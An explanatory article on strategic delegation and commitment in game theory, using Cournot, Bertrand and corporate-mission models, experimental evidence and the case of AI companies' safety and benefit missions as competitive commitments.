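# Stated missions and welfare objectives as strategic commitments: theory and the case of AI labs

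## Commitment, objectives and rivals' responses

Strategic delegation means giving decisions to an agent whose goal differs from the owner's, so that rivals respond differently. Economists developed the theory in the 1980s, partly to explain why owners who care only about profit often pay managers to pursue something else, such as sales or market share. The same theory applies to a company that adopts a public mission, or that counts the welfare of its customers or of society alongside its profit. If competitors expect the company to act on that goal, they may change their plans, which may leave the company better or worse off than if it pursued only profit. The theory has some practical relevance because the founders of several leading AI companies wrote safety or public benefit into the companies' stated purposes.

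### Schelling's argument

The theory rests on commitment, a prior step that changes what a player will later want to do or be able to do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which a buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. The buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that he will go no higher achieves little, because it isn't true. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

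Bringing in someone with different motives can also make a threat credible. Schelling's example is car insurance. An insurance company settling a claim after an accident can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it will face many more accidents and backing down in this one would damage its reputation in all of them. The other side knows this and bargains accordingly.

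He also illustrated the point with a numerical example. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between two moves. Column moves first and Row replies. A third person, the agent, initially makes no decisions but receives a payoff from every outcome.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side plays i | Row 5, Column 3, agent 2 | Row 0, Column 2, agent 1 |
| Row's side plays ii | Row 0, Column 4, agent 1 | Row 1, Column 5, agent 0 |

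When Row makes his own reply, he answers I with i, which gives him 5 rather than 0, and II with ii, which gives him 1 rather than 0. Column anticipates this and plays II, which gives Column 5 and Row 1. If Row instead hands his move irrevocably to the agent, the agent plays i because it is better for him whatever Column does. Column then gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so he plays I and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the agent's 2 out of his own winnings, he would keep 3. Delegation helps Row because the agent has different preferences and Column knows it, not because the agent is cleverer or tougher. Row must also be unable to take the move back, because if Column played II anyway, Row would want to overrule the agent and get 1 by playing ii.

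Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of the later mathematics of timing and information in games to Schelling's book. He notes that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

### The two-stage game

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, turned the argument into a model of two competing firms, each with an owner and a manager. The owners first choose, at the same time, the goals for which they will pay their managers. The managers then compete in the market, each knowing both contracts. Each owner cares only about profit, while the manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and sales, with weights the owner has chosen. If a non-profit goal such as safety replaces sales, the mission weight is how much that goal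 counts relative to profit. Economists solve the game backwards, first working out how managers with given goals would compete, and then which goals each owner would choose in anticipation of that competition.

Contracts of this sort exist. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, quotes General Motors' 2004 report to shareholders, in which the board's compensation committee tied bonuses to market share as well as net income. Merrill Lynch's committee listed market share among the factors in executive pay but said the whole programme served shareholder value. Ritz concedes that this evidence is selective, and a board can have other reasons for rewarding market share, but these firms clearly based pay partly on something other than what their owners wanted.

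### Best responses, and which way they slope

In the second stage, each player chooses a best response, which is the choice that serves that player best given what the others choose. In an example from Myerson, two people each decide whether to be friendly or aggressive toward the other. If the other person is friendly, being friendly gives a payoff of 50 and being aggressive gives 40. If the other person is aggressive, the payoffs are 0 and 20. Each person's best response is therefore to do what the other does. When each player's choice is a best response to the other's, neither has a reason to change alone, and the result is called a Nash equilibrium. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both Nash equilibria in this example, although both people are worse off under mutual aggression than under mutual friendliness.

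The oldest model of how firms respond to rivals is Antoine Cournot's, from 1838. Two sellers of an identical product each choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *q* earns *x*(120 − *x* − *q*), which is largest when *x* = 60 − *q*/2. This output is the firm's best response to *q*. Both firms are choosing their best response when each produces 40 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 1,600. The important feature of the model is that a firm does best to produce one unit fewer for every two extra units its rival produces.

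Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model changes only the timing. One firm sets its output first, and the other observes it before choosing its own. The leader does best by producing 60, to which the follower's best response is 30. The price falls to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 and the follower 900. This works only because the leader cannot change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader's best output would be 45, and a follower who expected the leader to cut back would have produced more than 30.

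An owner who cannot move first can get the same result through a manager. If one firm's manager values each unit sold at 30 on top of profit, and the rival knows this, the outputs are again 60 and 30. More generally, Ritz notes that when only one owner can set such incentives, that owner's manager in effect acts as a Stackelberg leader.

Commitment works differently when firms choose prices instead of quantities. Hill recounts in *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 17*, a commentary on a standard economics textbook, that Joseph Bertrand showed in 1883 that Cournot's spring-water producers would reach a different equilibrium if they chose prices. With identical products and equal costs, they undercut each other until the price reaches cost. Prices need not fall that far for goods that differ by brand and quality, such as tennis balls. Suppose a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 120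 − 2*p* + *r* units, again at no cost. Its best price is 30 + *r*/4, this time with a plus sign, so it rises with the rival's price. Both firms charge 40 and earn 3,200. If one firm could commit beforehand to a price of about 43, the other would raise its price to about 41. The first firm's profit would rise slightly, to about 3,214, and its rival's would rise more, to about 3,315.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) named these two patterns and gives a test for telling them apart. Choices are strategic substitutes when more by one player makes the other want to do less, as with the quantities above, and strategic complements when it makes the other want to do more, as with the prices. The test is whether aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises the profit its competitor would get from being slightly more aggressive too. Competition in either quantities or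 prices can produce either pattern, depending on the market. Quantities become complements, for instance, when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage.

Vroom (2006), in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, summarises the usual finding on which managers owners want. When firms' choices are substitutes, an owner wants an aggressive manager, whose high output makes rivals cut theirs. When choices are complements, the owner wants a soft manager, whose high prices rivals will follow. With substitutes, both owners tend to hire aggressive managers, and both earn less as a result.

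### Objectives, actions and words

An action commitment binds an agent to a particular act under stated conditions. The house buyer's bet is an example, because it commits him to refusing any price above $16,000. An AI company would make an action commitment by binding itself to pause the training of any model that failed a certain safety test. A conditional commitment is one whose terms depend on what rivals do, such as a commitment to pause only if competitors pause as well. An objective commitment fixes what the agent will pursue but leaves the acts open. Handing a claim to an insurer does this, as does a corporate charter or a manager's contract.

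Outsiders can usually tell whether a firm has kept a commitment to a specific action, but unforeseen circumstances may make that action pointless or ruinous. A firm committed to an objective can adapt its actions to new circumstances, but this flexibility makes it hard to tell when the firm has betrayed the objective. Schelling observed that a negotiator can hold out more firmly for a principle, such as cost-of-living increases, than for a bare figure like $2.0714. He also noted that the commitment loses value if an opponent can show that the principle has several meanings, because its audience can no longer tell what would count as keeping it. A mission to "benefit humanity" is especially vulnerable to this problem.

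Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be checked. Many mission statements are probably cheap talk, but words can sometimes commit a speaker. A prominent public declaration can do so if retreating from it would badly damage the speaker's reputation and people would learn of the retreat. Otherwise, as Schelling observed, the other side needs evidence it can inspect, such as a signed cheque received by post rather than a statement made over the telephone.

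### Sincere missions

A company's goal can have these effects even if its founders did not adopt it for strategic reasons. Competitors respond to what they expect the company to do, and the founders' motives matter to them only as a clue to that. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom distinguish a calculated tactic from an intuitive or accidental one, and that a sophisticated negotiator has trouble looking as obstinate as a man who really is obstinate. Ritz treats contractual incentives and personal preferences as interchangeable in strategic settings. A contract that rewards market share and a banker's own desire for a high place in the league tables both lead the firm away from maximizing profit, and rivals have to take either into account.

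Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost all games, and for almost all ways of distorting a goal, a player can gain by pursuing something slightly different from its true payoffs. Königstein and Müller (2000), in *Why firms should care for customers*, found that firms selling differentiated products can do better by giving weight to their own customers' welfare as well as profit. In their model, goals spread or die out according to the profits they bring, so nobody has to choose a goal for its strategic value.

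In these results, a firm can gain from distorting its objective in the right way and by the right amount, but a founder who picks a goal out of conviction has no particular reason to choose that distortion. A founder who cares about safety for its own sake could still count a competitor's extra caution as a success even if it brought no profit, whereas most of the models judge success by profit.

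### AI labs as a case of delegation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later released ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The two companies compete for customers, researchers and investment.

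In the two-stage game, a lab's founders and investors are the owners, its later management and boards are the agent, and its charter or published policy is the contract. Fershtman and Judd's definitions allow this, since their "owner" can be a board of directors or a chief executive. They also note that the outcome is the same if managers propose the goal and investors choose among the proposals, provided many potential managers compete for the job. Founders who write a mission and then seek capital fit that version fairly well, although the competition condition is doubtful when only a handful of people could credibly run such a company.

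The mapping is loose in other ways too. Founders often stay on as managers, so they are partly delegating to their later selves, who have more money at stake and new investors to answer to. It is also unclear what corresponds to output or price. It might be the pace of training, the date of a release or the amount a lab spends on safety, and competitors need not respond to all of these in the same direction. The "contract" can also be more or less binding. Vroom treats organisational structure as a long-term decision, as costly to reverse as a major investment in plant, and managers' pay as something firms change more often. By analogy, a lab's legal form should bind its management more tightly than a policy document that management can rewrite.

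A mission can change what competitors do only if it binds the lab. In Schelling's story, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, the people with power over a charter can agree to change it, which economists call renegotiation.

A mission works as a strategic commitment only if rivals see it and believe it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, arguing that firms seldom change them and that repeated dealings would eventually reveal them. Rivals can easily read a lab's published priorities, but they cannot easily tell which priorities settle an argument inside the company a week before a product launch.

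If a lab credibly commits to going slower, its rivals' best response might be to slow down too, or to speed up and take advantage of the opening. The strength and visibility of the commitment don't determine which. In the Cournot example, when one firm cuts its output from 40 units to 30, its rival raises output from 40 to 45, which offsets half of the cut.

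## How an owner gains by giving a manager a goal other than profit

John Vickers showed in 1985 that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by giving a manager a goal other than profit. Fershtman and Judd's two-stage game and Steven Sklivas's model, both published in 1987, are closely related. The examples below use Vickers's version, in which a manager maximises profit plus a fixed bonus for every unit produced.

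### One owner offers a bonus

Two firms make the same product. The price is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output, and each unit costs *c* to make. Suppose *a* − *c* is 60. If a firm makes *q* units and its rival makes *r*, its margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 60 − *q* − *r*, and its profit is *q*(60 − *q* − *r*). A manager who maximises profit makes (60 − *r*)/2 units. When both managers do this, each firm makes 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400.

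Now suppose one owner offers a bonus of θ per unit. The manager behaves as if each unit cost θ less to make, so the firm's best response rises to (60 + θ − *r*)/2. The rival's best response is still (60 − *q*)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

*q* = 20 + 2θ/3 and *r* = 20 − θ/3.

Every extra 3 of bonus therefore adds two units to the firm's output and takes one unit from its rival's. The margin is also 20 − θ/3, so the firm's profit is

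(20 + 2θ/3)(20 − θ/3) = 400 + 20θ/3 − 2θ²/9.

The owner's profit is largest when θ is 15. The firm then makes 30 units and its rival makes 15, the same outputs as a Stackelberg leader and follower. The margin is 15 per unit, so the firm earns 450 and the rival earns 225. In the theory, the bonus itself doesn't reduce the owner's profit, because managers compete for the job and the owner can lower the fixed salary by the same amount.

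The owner gains only because the rival cuts its output. If the rival kept making 20 units, a manager with a bonus of 15 would make 27.5, and the owner's profit would fall to about 344. A bonus of 1 would lower profit by only 0.25 if the rival stayed at 20, because a small change in output hardly affects profit near the most profitable level. When the rival responds, the same bonus raises the owner's profit by more than 6.

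Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, had the manager maximize a weighted sum of profit and revenue instead of profit and output, with the same effect. If a unit costs 40 to make, a manager who gives profit a weight of 0.625 and revenue a weight of 0.375 counts only 25 of that cost, and so chooses the same output as a manager who counts the full cost but receives a bonus of 15 per unit.

### Both owners offer bonuses

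The rival's owner has the same opportunity. If the two bonuses are θ₁ and θ₂, the first owner's profit is (60 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)(60 − θ₁ − θ₂)/9, and the bonus that maximises it is 15 − θ₂/4. An owner facing an aggressive rival should therefore offer a slightly smaller bonus, but should still offer one. Each bonus is a best response to the other when both are 12. Each firm then makes 24 units at a margin of 12 and earns 288, compared with the 400 it would earn if neither owner had offered a bonus.

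The difficulty is clearest if the only options are a bonus of 12 and no bonus. Each cell below gives the owner's profit, followed by the rival's.

| | Rival offers no bonus | Rival offers 12 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner offers no bonus | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Owner offers 12 per unit | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

Each owner does better by offering the bonus, whatever the rival does, but both would be better off if neither offered it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to drop the bonuses would not hold on its own, because either owner could gain 48 by breaking it.

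Customers gain when both owners offer bonuses. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, equals *Q*²/2 in this market and rises from 800 to 1,152. The firms' combined profits fall by 224, so total welfare (consumer surplus plus profits) rises from 1,600 to 1,728. Total welfare would reach its maximum of 1,800 if price equaled cost.

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe a real case that resembles this. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline set up a unit for the least developed countries and based its incentives on sales volume rather than profit. Prices there fell substantially. Other drug companies then adopted the same strategy, and competition became increasingly fierce. GlaxoSmithKline hoped to gain market share but may also have wanted goodwill, so the case illustrates the mechanism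 but doesn't prove that it was the motive.

When two firms differ enough, at least one of them can avoid the dilemma. In *Our product is unique*, Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021) studied two firms with similar but not identical products, whose owners can hire managers who overestimate how distinctive their own product is. Such managers worry less about the rival's output and so produce more. If the products are close substitutes and one is clearly better, the owner of the better one earns more when both owners hire this way than when neither does. Suppose an extra unit of the rival's product lowers a firm's price by 90% as much as an extra unit of its own, and customers will pay up to 10% more for the better product. Under the paper's formulas, the stronger firm then earns about 5% more profit than it would without delegation, and the weaker firm about a third less.

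### When firms compete on price

The advice reverses when firms choose prices. Suppose a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 60 − *p* + *r*/2 units, and production costs nothing. Its most profitable price is 30 + *r*/4. When both firms price this way, each charges 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

A sales bonus would now hurt the owner who offered it, because the manager would cut the firm's price to sell more and the rival would cut its own price in reply. The owner gains instead by deducting an amount *t* from the manager's pay for each unit sold, which raises the manager's best price to 30 + *r*/4 + *t*/2. If only one owner does this, the best deduction is about 5.4. That firm charges about 42.9, and its rival raises its price to about 40.7. Profits rise to about 1,607 for the owner who committed to the deduction and about 1,658 for the other owner.

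When both owners choose their managers' incentives, each deducts about 5.5 per unit. Both firms charge about 43.6, sell about 38.2 units and earn about 1,666. Each owner has made its manager compete less aggressively, and both owners are better off, so they do not face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm's profit rises roughly a third of the way from 1,600 to the 1,800 it could earn if they colluded on a price of 60. Customers are worse off because prices are higher. Sklivas concluded that delegation lowers total welfare when firms' choices are strategic complements, whereas it raises total welfare in the output example.

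### Missions that count customers' welfare

Economists who study corporate social responsibility usually replace the sales bonus with consumer surplus, which is closer to a mission. The manager then maximises profit + θ*Q*²/2, where θ is the weight on the mission. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm suggest that a firm could commit to such a goal by signing an appropriate charter or appointing a manager known to have social concerns.

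The mechanism is nearly the same as before. One more unit of output raises consumer surplus by *Q*, so the mission acts like a bonus of θ*Q* per unit. If only one firm has a mission, its owner earns the most when θ, the weight on consumer surplus, is 1/3. Total output is then 45, the implied bonus is 15 per unit, and the firms again make 30 and 15 units and earn 450 and 225. An owner with no interest in customers would therefore choose to give their welfare a third as much weight as profit.

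If the rival's weight is θ′, an owner's best weight is (1 − θ′)²/(3 − θ′). When both owners choose their weights this way, each settles on about 0.22. Each firm then makes about 23.4 units at a margin of about 13.2 and earns about 308. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one than with output bonuses, where each firm's profit fell to 288.

It is milder because a manager who counts consumer surplus cuts output less when the rival expands. The rival's expansion raises *Q*, which raises the implied bonus on the manager's own output. With a weight of 0.22, the manager cuts output by about 0.44 of a unit for every unit the rival adds, compared with half a unit for a manager who receives a fixed bonus or none. Since expanding makes the rival cut back less, each owner has less reason to encourage it.

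A profit-seeking owner who can choose the manager's goal earns at least as much with consumer surplus as with revenue. Andaluz and Jarne's *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool* analyses a game in which each owner first picks a type of contract and then sets its weights. When *a* − *c* is 60, the paper's formulas give the following profits for the owner choosing the row.

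| | Rival's manager: profit only | Rival's manager: profit and revenue | Rival's manager: profit and consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 400 | 225 | 225 |
| Profit and revenue | 450 | 288 | 278 |
| Profit and consumer surplus | 450 | 322 | 308 |

In the only equilibrium, both owners choose consumer surplus as their manager's goal. The owners in this model care only about money, so a social mission is not necessarily evidence of a social motive.

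The strategic case for a mission weakens as more firms compete. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formula, the equilibrium weight is about 0.20 with three identical firms and 0.09 with ten, and it approaches zero as the number grows. When costs differ, the firm with lower costs chooses a larger weight, produces more and earns more, while its rival chooses a smaller weight or none. In the example here, a firm would produce nothing if its unit cost were 20 higher than its rival's, whereas without missions the gap would have to reach 30.

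Data on whether social responsibility raises profits are hard to interpret. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships* (Hino and Zennyo, 2015) cites a survey of 109 analyses of the link between companies' social responsibility and their financial performance. The link was positive in 54, negative in 7, insignificant in 28 and mixed in 20. A positive correlation might mean that missions raise profits, but it might equally mean that firms with a cost advantage have more to gain from a mission, as Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model implies.

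When firms compete on price, the mission loses its strategic value. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm found that both firms then choose a weight of zero, however different their products are, and Hino and Zennyo report the same. The price example above shows why. If one firm gave consumer surplus a weight of a tenth, it would lower its price from 40 to about 37.8, its rival would cut its own to about 39.4, and the first firm's profit would fall from 1,600 to about 1,584. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm add that a mission could still pay if customers preferred to buy from responsible firms, because it would then make the firm's product more distinctive. That benefit doesn't depend on changing how the firm's manager competes.

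### Keeping other firms out

A mission can also affect how many firms compete. Missions lower profits in the short run, so if each firm also has a fixed cost of staying in business, some may have to leave. In an example from Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, applied to a market of the size used here, each firm has fixed costs of between about 122 and 144. Four profit-maximising firms could survive, but only two firms with missions could. Together, the two would earn more than the four would have, and they would make about 46.8 units instead of 48. Customers would be slightly worse off, even though the mission is supposed to serve them. Total welfare would still rise, because society would pay for two sets of fixed costs instead of four.

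An established firm can use the same effect deliberately. A monopolist with no threat of entry has no strategic use for a mission, so it makes 30 units and earns 900. Now suppose one other firm could enter by paying an entry cost, and could adopt a mission of its own. If the entry cost is above 450, that firm would stay out even if the monopolist cared only about profit, so the monopolist still has no strategic use for a mission.

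For entry costs between about 12 and 450, the monopolist does best by adopting a mission just strong enough to make entry unprofitable. With an entry cost of 100, the necessary weight is about 0.61. The monopolist then produces about 43 units and earns about 730, which is less than 900 but far more than the roughly 350 it would earn if it let the entrant in. Below an entry cost of about 12, deterrence is too expensive, so the monopolist lets the entrant in and chooses a weight of about 0.48, while the entrant chooses 0.11.

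Customers may be better or worse off than if two firms without missions had competed. With an entry cost of 100, the monopolist makes 43 units, more than the 40 the two firms would have made. With an entry cost between 150 and 400, a weaker mission is enough to keep the entrant out, and customers get less than they would have from the two firms.

The strategy depends on the mission staying in force. Once the entrant is gone, the monopolist would earn 900 rather than 730 by dropping the mission, and an entrant that expected this would have less reason to stay out.

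### Missions that count everyone's welfare

Consumer surplus leaves out other firms' profits, which a mission to benefit society as a whole would presumably include. In Hino and Zennyo's model, each manager maximizes a weighted average of profit and total welfare. If only one firm has such a mission, the best weight on welfare is 1/2, and the outputs are again 30 and 15. But when both owners choose at once, they end up putting all the weight on welfare, so the price falls to cost and neither firm makes any profit.

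If one owner puts a weight of α on welfare, the other's best reply is a weight of 1/(2 − α), which is larger than α whenever α is less than 1. The best reply to 1/2 is 2/3, the best reply to 2/3 is 3/4, and so on up to 1. An owner therefore answers a higher weight by raising its own, whereas with fixed bonuses or consumer surplus, an owner answers a more aggressive rival with a weaker incentive.

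A manager with this goal cares less about which firm makes a unit, because the rival's profit counts too. At a weight of 1/2, the manager cuts output by two-thirds of a unit for every unit the rival adds. The rival's owner therefore gains more from aggression against this manager than against one who maximizes only profit, and much more than against one who counts consumer surplus.

The outcome changes if the owners choose in turn. The owner who goes first does best to adopt no mission, because the other owner would respond to any weight on welfare with a larger one. The second owner then chooses a weight of 1/2. The firm with the mission makes 30 units and earns 450, while the firm that pursues only profit makes 15 and earns 225. So the mission-driven firm can be more profitable than its rival, provided the rival has already committed to pursuing only profit.

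These results also show why it is hard to predict how a mission to "benefit humanity" would affect a market. Two companies with this mission could both remain profitable if their managers take it to mean serving customers. But if the managers take it to mean total welfare, including the rival's profits, competition could leave neither company with anything to reinvest.

### Missions of restraint

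In the output models, all of these missions work by getting the manager to produce more than a profit-seeker would, which leads the rival to produce less. A lab whose mission was to make AI as cheap and widely available as possible would fit this pattern fairly well.

A safety mission is usually a promise to train or release less, or to do so later, than profit alone would suggest. Suppose the sign of the bonus in the output example is reversed, so that the manager treats each unit as doing 15 worth of harm. The firm cuts its output from 20 to 10, and its rival raises its own from 20 to 25. The firm's profit falls from 400 to 250, while the rival's rises to 625. An owner who cared only about profit would not choose this mission.

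In the price example, the deduction for each unit sold makes the manager care less about volume, and this restraint is profitable for the owner because the rival raises its price as well. But the models of corporate social responsibility in which missions are profitable because they raise output imply that a mission that lowers output would weaken the company's competitive position. A founder therefore can't infer from that literature that a safety mission will strengthen it. Restraint is profitable through its effect on rivals only if they respond with restraint of their own.

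### Laboratory tests

The models assume that managers respond to each other's goals exactly according to their incentives. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested this with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin, most of them studying business or economics. They used the same market as this section, where the price is 60 minus total output and there are no production costs.

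Each market had two owners and two managers, and each owner kept the same manager throughout. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit, the equilibrium bonus. All four participants then learned which contracts the owners had chosen. Each manager picked an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28, using tables that showed what every combination would pay. Everyone earned real money based on the results.

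The researchers ran three versions, with 24 students in each. In the first, the same two firms faced each other for all 15 years, and managers chose outputs four times a year. In the second, managers also chose four times a year, but each firm faced a randomly chosen rival every year. In the third, the rival also changed every year, but managers chose only once a year. The theory predicts that owners should offer the bonus in all three versions.

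Owners chose the bonus in only 17.8% of cases when they had a fixed rival, 16.1% when the rival changed and managers chose four times a year, and 26.7% when the rival changed and managers chose once a year. Experience did not bring them closer to the prediction. In the version with changing rivals and four choices a year, use of the bonus declined significantly over the experiment as a whole, and no owner chose it in the final five years.

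The managers' behavior explains this. In theory, when only one manager had a bonus, that manager would make 28 units and the other would cut back to 16. With a fixed rival, the actual averages were 24.3 and 23.0. Even in the version with one choice a year, which came closest to the theory, they were 26.3 and 20.6. The managers without a bonus didn't cut back as far as predicted, and those with one didn't fully press their advantage.

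In an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), Huck, Müller and Normann worked out how this behaviour affected the owners. Their theoretical figures differ slightly from those above because they rounded and adjusted the payoffs.

| Owner's average profit | Neither offers bonus | Only this owner offers bonus | Only the other offers bonus | Both offer bonus |
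|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 400 | 450 | 260 | 290 |
| Fixed rival, four choices a year | 416 | 293 | 272 | 253 |
| Changing rival, four choices a year | 414 | 332 | 295 | 265 |
| Changing rival, one choice a year | 358 | 343 | 259 | 238 |

In every version, an owner earned more without the bonus, whatever the other owner did, so the owners no longer faced a prisoner's dilemma. Owners who avoided the bonus may have been partly cooperating with each other, but this was also their most profitable choice given how the managers behaved. The figures for cases where both owners used the bonus are unreliable, since this happened only 13 times in the whole experiment.

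Huck and colleagues suggest that managers without a bonus disliked falling behind and were willing to lose money to prevent it. The payoff tables show that the loss was small. Against a rival making 28 units, a manager without a bonus would earn 33 points by cutting output to 16 units and 31 by staying at 20. Staying at 20 would reduce the other manager's pay from 67 points to 55. A real company might behave differently if its shareholders watched profits closely, but the model itself, and not just the experiment, implies that when a firm cuts output by less than it should, it loses little and its rival loses a good deal.

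The experiment also offered owners only one size of bonus and covered only competition in which choices are strategic substitutes. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, removed both limits in an experiment with 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each owner could choose any weight between 0 and 2 for their own payoff in the manager's goal, and the rival owner's payoff received 1 minus that weight. A weight of 1 gave the manager the same goal as the owner. A higher weight rewarded the manager for lowering the rival's payoff, and a lower weight rewarded the manager for raising it.

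With substitutes, the theory predicts a weight of 1.4, and the owners chose 1.38 on average. Almost three-quarters of their choices were above 1. Managers in weak positions again produced more than they should have, but not by enough to make aggressive contracts clearly unprofitable. As in the theory, aggressive contracts on both sides left the owners worse off. They earned about 64.5 points on average, compared with the 73.5 predicted if each manager had shared the owner's interest.

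The prediction failed with complements. Owners should have chosen a soft weight of 0.6, but they chose 1.19 on average, and about 60% of choices were aggressive. They earned about 44.6 points, but could have earned 67.2 if they had all chosen soft weights. Potters and Yang think this happened because managers were already cooperating more than their contracts gave them reason to, so owners had less to gain from encouraging cooperation.

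The close match in the substitutes case should be interpreted with some caution. Potters and Yang calculate that, given how the managers actually behaved, the equilibrium weight in that case would have been about 1.16, so the owners were more aggressive than strategy alone would justify. Owners also tended to choose aggressive contracts in the complements case, where the theory predicted soft ones. Some of them may have liked competitive contracts. The better evidence for the theory is that owners chose significantly more aggressive contracts with substitutes than with complements.

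Data from real companies support the same conclusion, although pay can affect competition as well as respond to it. Potters and Yang describe a 2006 study by Simi Kedia, who found that executives' pay depended less on profit and more on sales in industries where firms' choices were substitutes than in those where they were complements. They also cite a 2018 study by Matthew Bloomfield of industries where firms compete on quantity. Revenue-based pay was more common in the more concentrated of these industries, but only after new rules forced companies to disclose executives' contracts.

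## Mission statements that rivals have reason to copy

In the output models above, a mission is profitable because it makes the rival produce less. A mission might also be profitable because it gives the rival reason to adopt one too. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022), later revised as *Strategic Corporate Purpose* (2023), models this second case. Its main example is a clean technology that becomes cheap only when several firms use it. A carmaker that switches to electric vehicles on its own will find few charging stations and expensive batteries, but if its competitors also switch, costs fall for all of them.

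### The technology game

Two firms sell the same product, and their owners care only about profit. The owners simultaneously choose a mission weight of either zero or θ for their firms. Each firm sees the other's weight and then picks the old technology or the clean one. A firm with weight θ values using the clean technology at θ, on top of its profit. The firms then compete on quantity.

If both firms adopt the clean technology, their costs are lower than with the old one. If only one adopts it, that firm's costs are so high that it can't sell anything, even at the price a monopolist would charge. In Albuquerque and Cabral's numerical example, each firm earns 1/18 when both keep the old technology and 1/12 when both adopt the clean one. If only one adopts it, the adopter earns nothing and its rival earns 1/8.

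| Firm's profit, rival's profit | Rival keeps old | Rival adopts clean |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps old | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Firm adopts clean | 0, 9 | 6, 6 |

A firm that cares only about profit keeps the old technology whatever its rival does, because it earns 4 instead of 0 if the rival also keeps it and 9 instead of 6 if the rival switches. Two such firms therefore earn 4 each, although they would earn 6 each if both switched, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

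Now suppose θ is 0.05, or 3.6 on the same scale. If the rival adopts, a firm with a mission values adopting at 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 and keeping the old technology at 9, so it adopts. If the rival keeps the old technology, adopting is worth 3.6 and keeping the old technology is worth 4. The firm therefore adopts only if its rival does.

Adopting the new technology lowers a firm's profit by 4 if its rival keeps the old one and by 3 if the rival also adopts. The choices are therefore strategic complements, but a firm that cares only about profit won't adopt in either case. A mission weight between 3 and 4 outweighs the lost profit only when the rival also adopts.

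### Three equilibria

Albuquerque and Cabral describe three equilibria. In one, neither owner adopts a mission, both firms keep the old technology, and each earns 4. If only one owner adopted a mission, nothing would change, because both firms would still keep the old technology.

In the equilibrium that both owners prefer, both adopt missions, both firms use the clean technology, and each firm earns 6. Neither owner wants to drop the mission, because both firms would then go back to the old technology and earn 4 each. Lower costs also lead to lower prices, which raise consumer surplus from 8 to 12 on the same scale.

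But both owners can also adopt missions without anything changing. If each firm expects the other to keep the old technology, both keep it and earn 4. An outsider would probably conclude that the missions were empty, although each firm does put a weight of 3.6 on the clean technology and lacks only the confidence that the other will adopt it. Albuquerque and Cabral find this outcome less plausible than the one in which both firms adopt the clean technology, since both would then be better off, but they accept that the model allows it.

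The mission weight determines how confident a firm must be that its rival will adopt before it adopts too. At a weight of 3.6, a firm adopts if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will. At 3.1, it would have to be more than 90% sure.

The missions have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other and the difficulty is reaching the better outcome.

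### Why a leader helps, and why the leader waits

A firm can't lead its industry out of the prisoner's dilemma by adopting the clean technology first, because its rival would keep the old technology and take the whole market. Making the investment irreversible wouldn't change the rival's best response.

If one owner leads by adopting a mission, the rival's owner earns 4 without a mission and, provided both firms expect the missions to work, 6 with one. The rival's owner therefore follows, and both firms adopt the clean technology. Albuquerque and Cabral add in a footnote that a real leader would not adopt the technology until its rival had declared the same interest, because adopting it alone would put the leader out of the market. So although the leader has made an objective commitment, it behaves as if it had made a conditional one.

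This industry's need for a leader is a little odd, because adopting a mission is free in the model and an owner who does so earns either 4 or 6, never less than by staying out. The case for leadership is stronger if missions cost something. Suppose each owner must give up 1 to adopt a mission, perhaps in legal fees or lost flexibility. An owner who adopts one alone then earns 3, and two who succeed together earn 5 each, so an owner has a reason to wait until the other seems likely to follow. The cost also makes the failed equilibrium less likely, because no owner would pay 1 for a mission while expecting both firms to keep the old technology. A rival who sees the payment can therefore infer that the owner expects a different outcome.

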